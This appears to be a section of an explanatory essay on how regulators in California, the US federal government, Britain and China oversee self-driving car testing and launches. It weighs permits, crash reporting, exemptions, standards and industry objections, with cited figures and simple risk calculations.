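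Employees who see deadlines compromising safety testing need somewhere to report it. Uber's executives reportedly did not reply to Robbie Miller's warning. A good reporting system requires somebody outside the chain of command to answer by a set date, and protects the person who complained. But having a reporting system doesn't guarantee that employees are free from pressure. Many of the Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA had felt undue pressure, even though nearly everyone in that role knew how to report it.

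Federal law bars retaliation against car industry employees who report safety defects. It also lets NHTSA pay a whistleblower 10 to 30% of the penalties when those penalties exceed $1 million. This helps someone who knows about a concealed defect more than someone who knows about a cancelled test. No federal rule requires the test, so cancelling it may not lead to a penalty.

### California's permits

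California goes further than any other state in putting the decision to launch outside the company. Under rules its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on April 28, 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to launch a commercial service. Cars must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy trucks 500,000, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

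These distances are too short to show that a vehicle is safe. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 100,000 miles without an injury rules out only rates above

3 / 100,000 = 3,000 injuries per 100 million miles

This is about 39 times the rate for human drivers. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover the required 100,000 miles in 20 days, which would hardly delay anyone. A million miles in trucks is better evidence, but it still rules out only rates of about four times the human rate or higher.

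The safety case is likely to matter more than the mileage. It must cover the software, equipment failures, cybersecurity and daily operations, and California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lets the department consult outside experts. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the department will judge the substance of the case, not just check that it was submitted. Before it grants a launch permit, the department must be satisfied that the testing shows no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that phrase, so the decision could depend on how strict the official is.

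A company also needs a new approval to make certain changes, such as operating on different days. The approval requires an updated safety case and, for cars, 25,000 more test miles. This protects the testing if a parent company suddenly demands a night service. But an ordinary software update may not change where or when the cars drive, and the update behind Waymo's school bus problem did not.

The California DMV has also replaced its intervention reports, the source of the "miles per intervention" figures that companies could easily manipulate. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders wanted to avoid reporting routine, harmless cases. Companies now report system failures, cars that get stuck and hard braking. Test miles must also cover the whole area and conditions of the planned service, which makes it harder to collect them all in quiet suburbs.

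If officials ask about every instance of hard braking in the new figures, a company awaiting a permit may be tempted to reduce the number by making its cars brake less readily. Uber's engineers limited hard braking for other reasons, and the result was dangerous. Officials would also need to look at near misses to find cases in which a car should have braked harder.

Permits have clearly affected launches. In early 2026, Tesla was removing employees from its robotaxis in Austin, while its permit still required a human driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company had the same software, owner and promises to investors in both places, so the rules probably explain much of the difference. Permits also accounted for part of the 33 months Cruise needed to start driverless service in San Francisco. But neither case shows that the extra time led to better testing.

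California's regulators also missed the fault that caused Cruise's worst crash when they approved its driverless service. They suspended the company's permits in October 2023. The new safety case might have led someone to ask what the car would do with a person underneath it. But officials can only question the evidence they receive, and Boeing got the FAA's approval for the 737 MAX without passing on its test pilot's warning about MCAS. The British and Californian systems therefore depend heavily on penalties for hiding information.

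The new rules give California more options after a launch. Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. The department can also limit a fleet's size, speed, operating area or driving in bad weather. An official who can only suspend a whole company may hesitate over a moderate problem, because thousands of passengers would lose their service. Limiting the fleet to, say, 200 cars until the company fixes the fault is a much easier decision.

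### Crash reports and the Zoox exemption

Federal oversight mostly starts after the cars are on the road. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Before that, the agency often learned of such crashes from the news or the police. It received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving driver assistance between June 2025 and the end of the year, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The agency's follow-up with companies contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

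The recalls are the clearest evidence that a reporting rule gets faults fixed, but those faults had already gotten past the companies' own tests. Crash reports can still protect testing indirectly, because a manager who expects a fault to become public has less to gain by releasing the car early. The effect is weaker if the manager expects to leave before NHTSA acts.

NHTSA can control a launch more directly when a vehicle doesn't meet existing equipment standards. Zoox's robotaxi, for example, has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox itself certified in 2022 that the vehicle met the standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation. According to Just Auto, the agency closed it in August 2025 by allowing Zoox to run demonstrations on condition that the company remove or cover its claims of full compliance.

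On July 29, 2026, Zoox became the first company approved to run a paid service with robotaxis built this way. The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and Zoox planned to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas on August 10, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*. Federal rules therefore delayed Zoox's business by years. But the eight standards involved cover features such as windscreen wipers, mirrors, lamps, brakes and crash protection. Zoox may have used the time to improve its software, but the standards did not require it to.

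The conditions of the exemption do cover how the cars drive. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can change the terms based on how the vehicles behave. The agency first authorises a limited service and can approve a larger one when the company asks. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters, "We have the ability to pull the exemption", according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026).

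This exemption process is the closest federal practice comes to independent sign-off at each stage of a launch, but whether a company must go through it depends on the vehicle's physical design. A company needs no exemption to install equally untested software in a car with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. Tesla also tried to avoid the process by certifying the Cybercab on its own, and NHTSA is now investigating that certification.

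Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles that same July because they might not detect heavy smoke. NHTSA had already warned the industry about cars entering emergency scenes, and the warning may have led Zoox to find the problem. Yet NHTSA approved the paid service within weeks. It may have been satisfied with the repair, but it was also under pressure because the government wanted American companies to launch. The agency announced the approval in a press release headed *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. A regulator that has promised faster approvals may be less willing to ask for six more months of tests.

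### Federal driving standards

NHTSA started work in March 2026 on the first federal standards for how automated cars drive, and Morrison expects to develop them by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The law requires such standards to be objective, so any competent laboratory should be able to run the test and get the same result. It is easier to write an objective test of whether a car stops for a school bus than of whether a company has tested enough.

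A manager would find it hard to argue with an objective test just before a launch. But companies would know the test in advance and could prepare their software for it, so they might pass without handling similar situations it doesn't cover well. NHTSA is also funding a consortium with a branch of SAE International to gather data for the standards. The consortium's budget is $5 million over three years, less than General Motors was spending on Cruise each day in 2023.

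In June 2026 the United States voted with China, Japan and Europe for new United Nations rules on automated driving. The draft covered safety management systems, safety cases and monitoring after release, which included much of what the NTSB had wanted from Uber. American companies don't have to follow the rules until NHTSA adopts them domestically. The agency is updating its own safety guidance for the first time since 2017, but following it is voluntary.

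Congress has mostly debated how far to loosen restrictions on the industry. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have required safety assessments, raised the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles to as many as 100,000 and kept states from setting their own performance rules. The Senate never passed its version. House members drafted a successor in early 2026 that would require companies to write a safety case. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a narrower bill to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

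### Britain and China

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself on public roads, and a named company remains responsible for how it drives. The safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold relevant safety information or give false information, and individual managers can face prosecution. The penalties are heavier if someone then dies or suffers a serious injury. A manager who left a failed cyclist test out of an application to meet a launch date would risk prison. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026, so there is no record yet of how the full system affects testing.

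China acted after a fatal crash involving driver assistance. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui province with the system on when it came to a section closed for roadworks. According to Xiaomi, the car issued a warning and began to slow, and the driver took over. Seconds later it hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, killing three university students.

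In April the industry ministry called in about 60 car industry representatives and told them not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving", or to test unfinished features on customers through remote updates. Companies would also need approval before sending out certain updates. The ministry had already tightened its control of updates in February, so the crash was not the only reason for the new restrictions.

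The restriction on updates addresses one way deadlines can weaken testing. If a carmaker can release an unfinished feature and fix it the following month, its managers have less reason to wait for the last tests. The advertising rule may help keep drivers watching the road. Tesla had already paused a free trial of its driver assistance in China that March while it waited for approval, which suggests the rules can delay a release.

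In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled almost 117,000 SU7s to update the software. The Chinese regulator found that the motorway system might not adequately recognise or respond to some extreme situations. Like most of the American recalls, this one came after the cars had reached customers. Approving updates in advance could also delay repairs. Waymo needed less than two weeks to send its school bus correction to every car, and a month's wait for approval would have kept the faulty version on the road longer. A sensible rule would let urgent repairs through quickly while checking new features.

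### The industry's objections

Companies complain that oversight is expensive. The test miles are cheap for a large developer. If a truck averages 50 mph and its safety driver costs $40 an hour, the first 500,000 miles in California would cost $400,000 in wages, about what Aurora lost every five hours in 2024. Delay and paperwork cost more. Covington notes that California's reports overlap with NHTSA's and that companies may have to allow extra time for approvals whenever they change their service. Companies also objected that the required safety case was broader than the one in UL 4600, and they worried about showing trade secrets to outside reviewers. The department kept the requirement and promised to protect the secrets by contract.

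State rules also differ. A company with cars in ten states could need ten sets of documents, and states are still writing rules for driverless trucks amid public wariness and lawsuits, according to Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*. NHTSA wants a single national standard to replace a "patchwork regulatory landscape" that it says has stifled innovation. This would be simpler and would stop companies from moving to the most lenient state, as Uber did. But the federal driving standard doesn't exist yet. If Congress cancelled the state permits first, most companies would again be the only ones judging whether their cars are safe.

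Competition with China is a weaker objection to outside rules than it used to be, because China has restricted its own carmakers since the Xiaomi crash and voted for the same United Nations rules as the United States. American companies can hardly argue that safety cases would put them at a disadvantage if their Chinese competitors have to write them too. A country that approves cars in a month still has an advantage over one that takes a year, and Morrison says NHTSA's approach will keep the United States in the lead.

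The most serious objection is that delay costs lives. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, makes a version of it, calling the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Waymo's figures show what might be at stake. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Suppose a permit delays 1,000 such cars for three months and each would have driven 100 miles a day. Over 9.1 million miles, the delay would lead to

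9.1 × (3.77 − 0.67) ≈ 28 more injury crashes

if people drove those miles themselves. But if another company's cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers, the same delay would prevent about 34 injury crashes. A company that has not yet driven many miles may not know which of these describes its cars. For such a company, a review lasting a few months is easier to justify than it would be for one with Waymo's record, provided that officials use the time to examine the tests.
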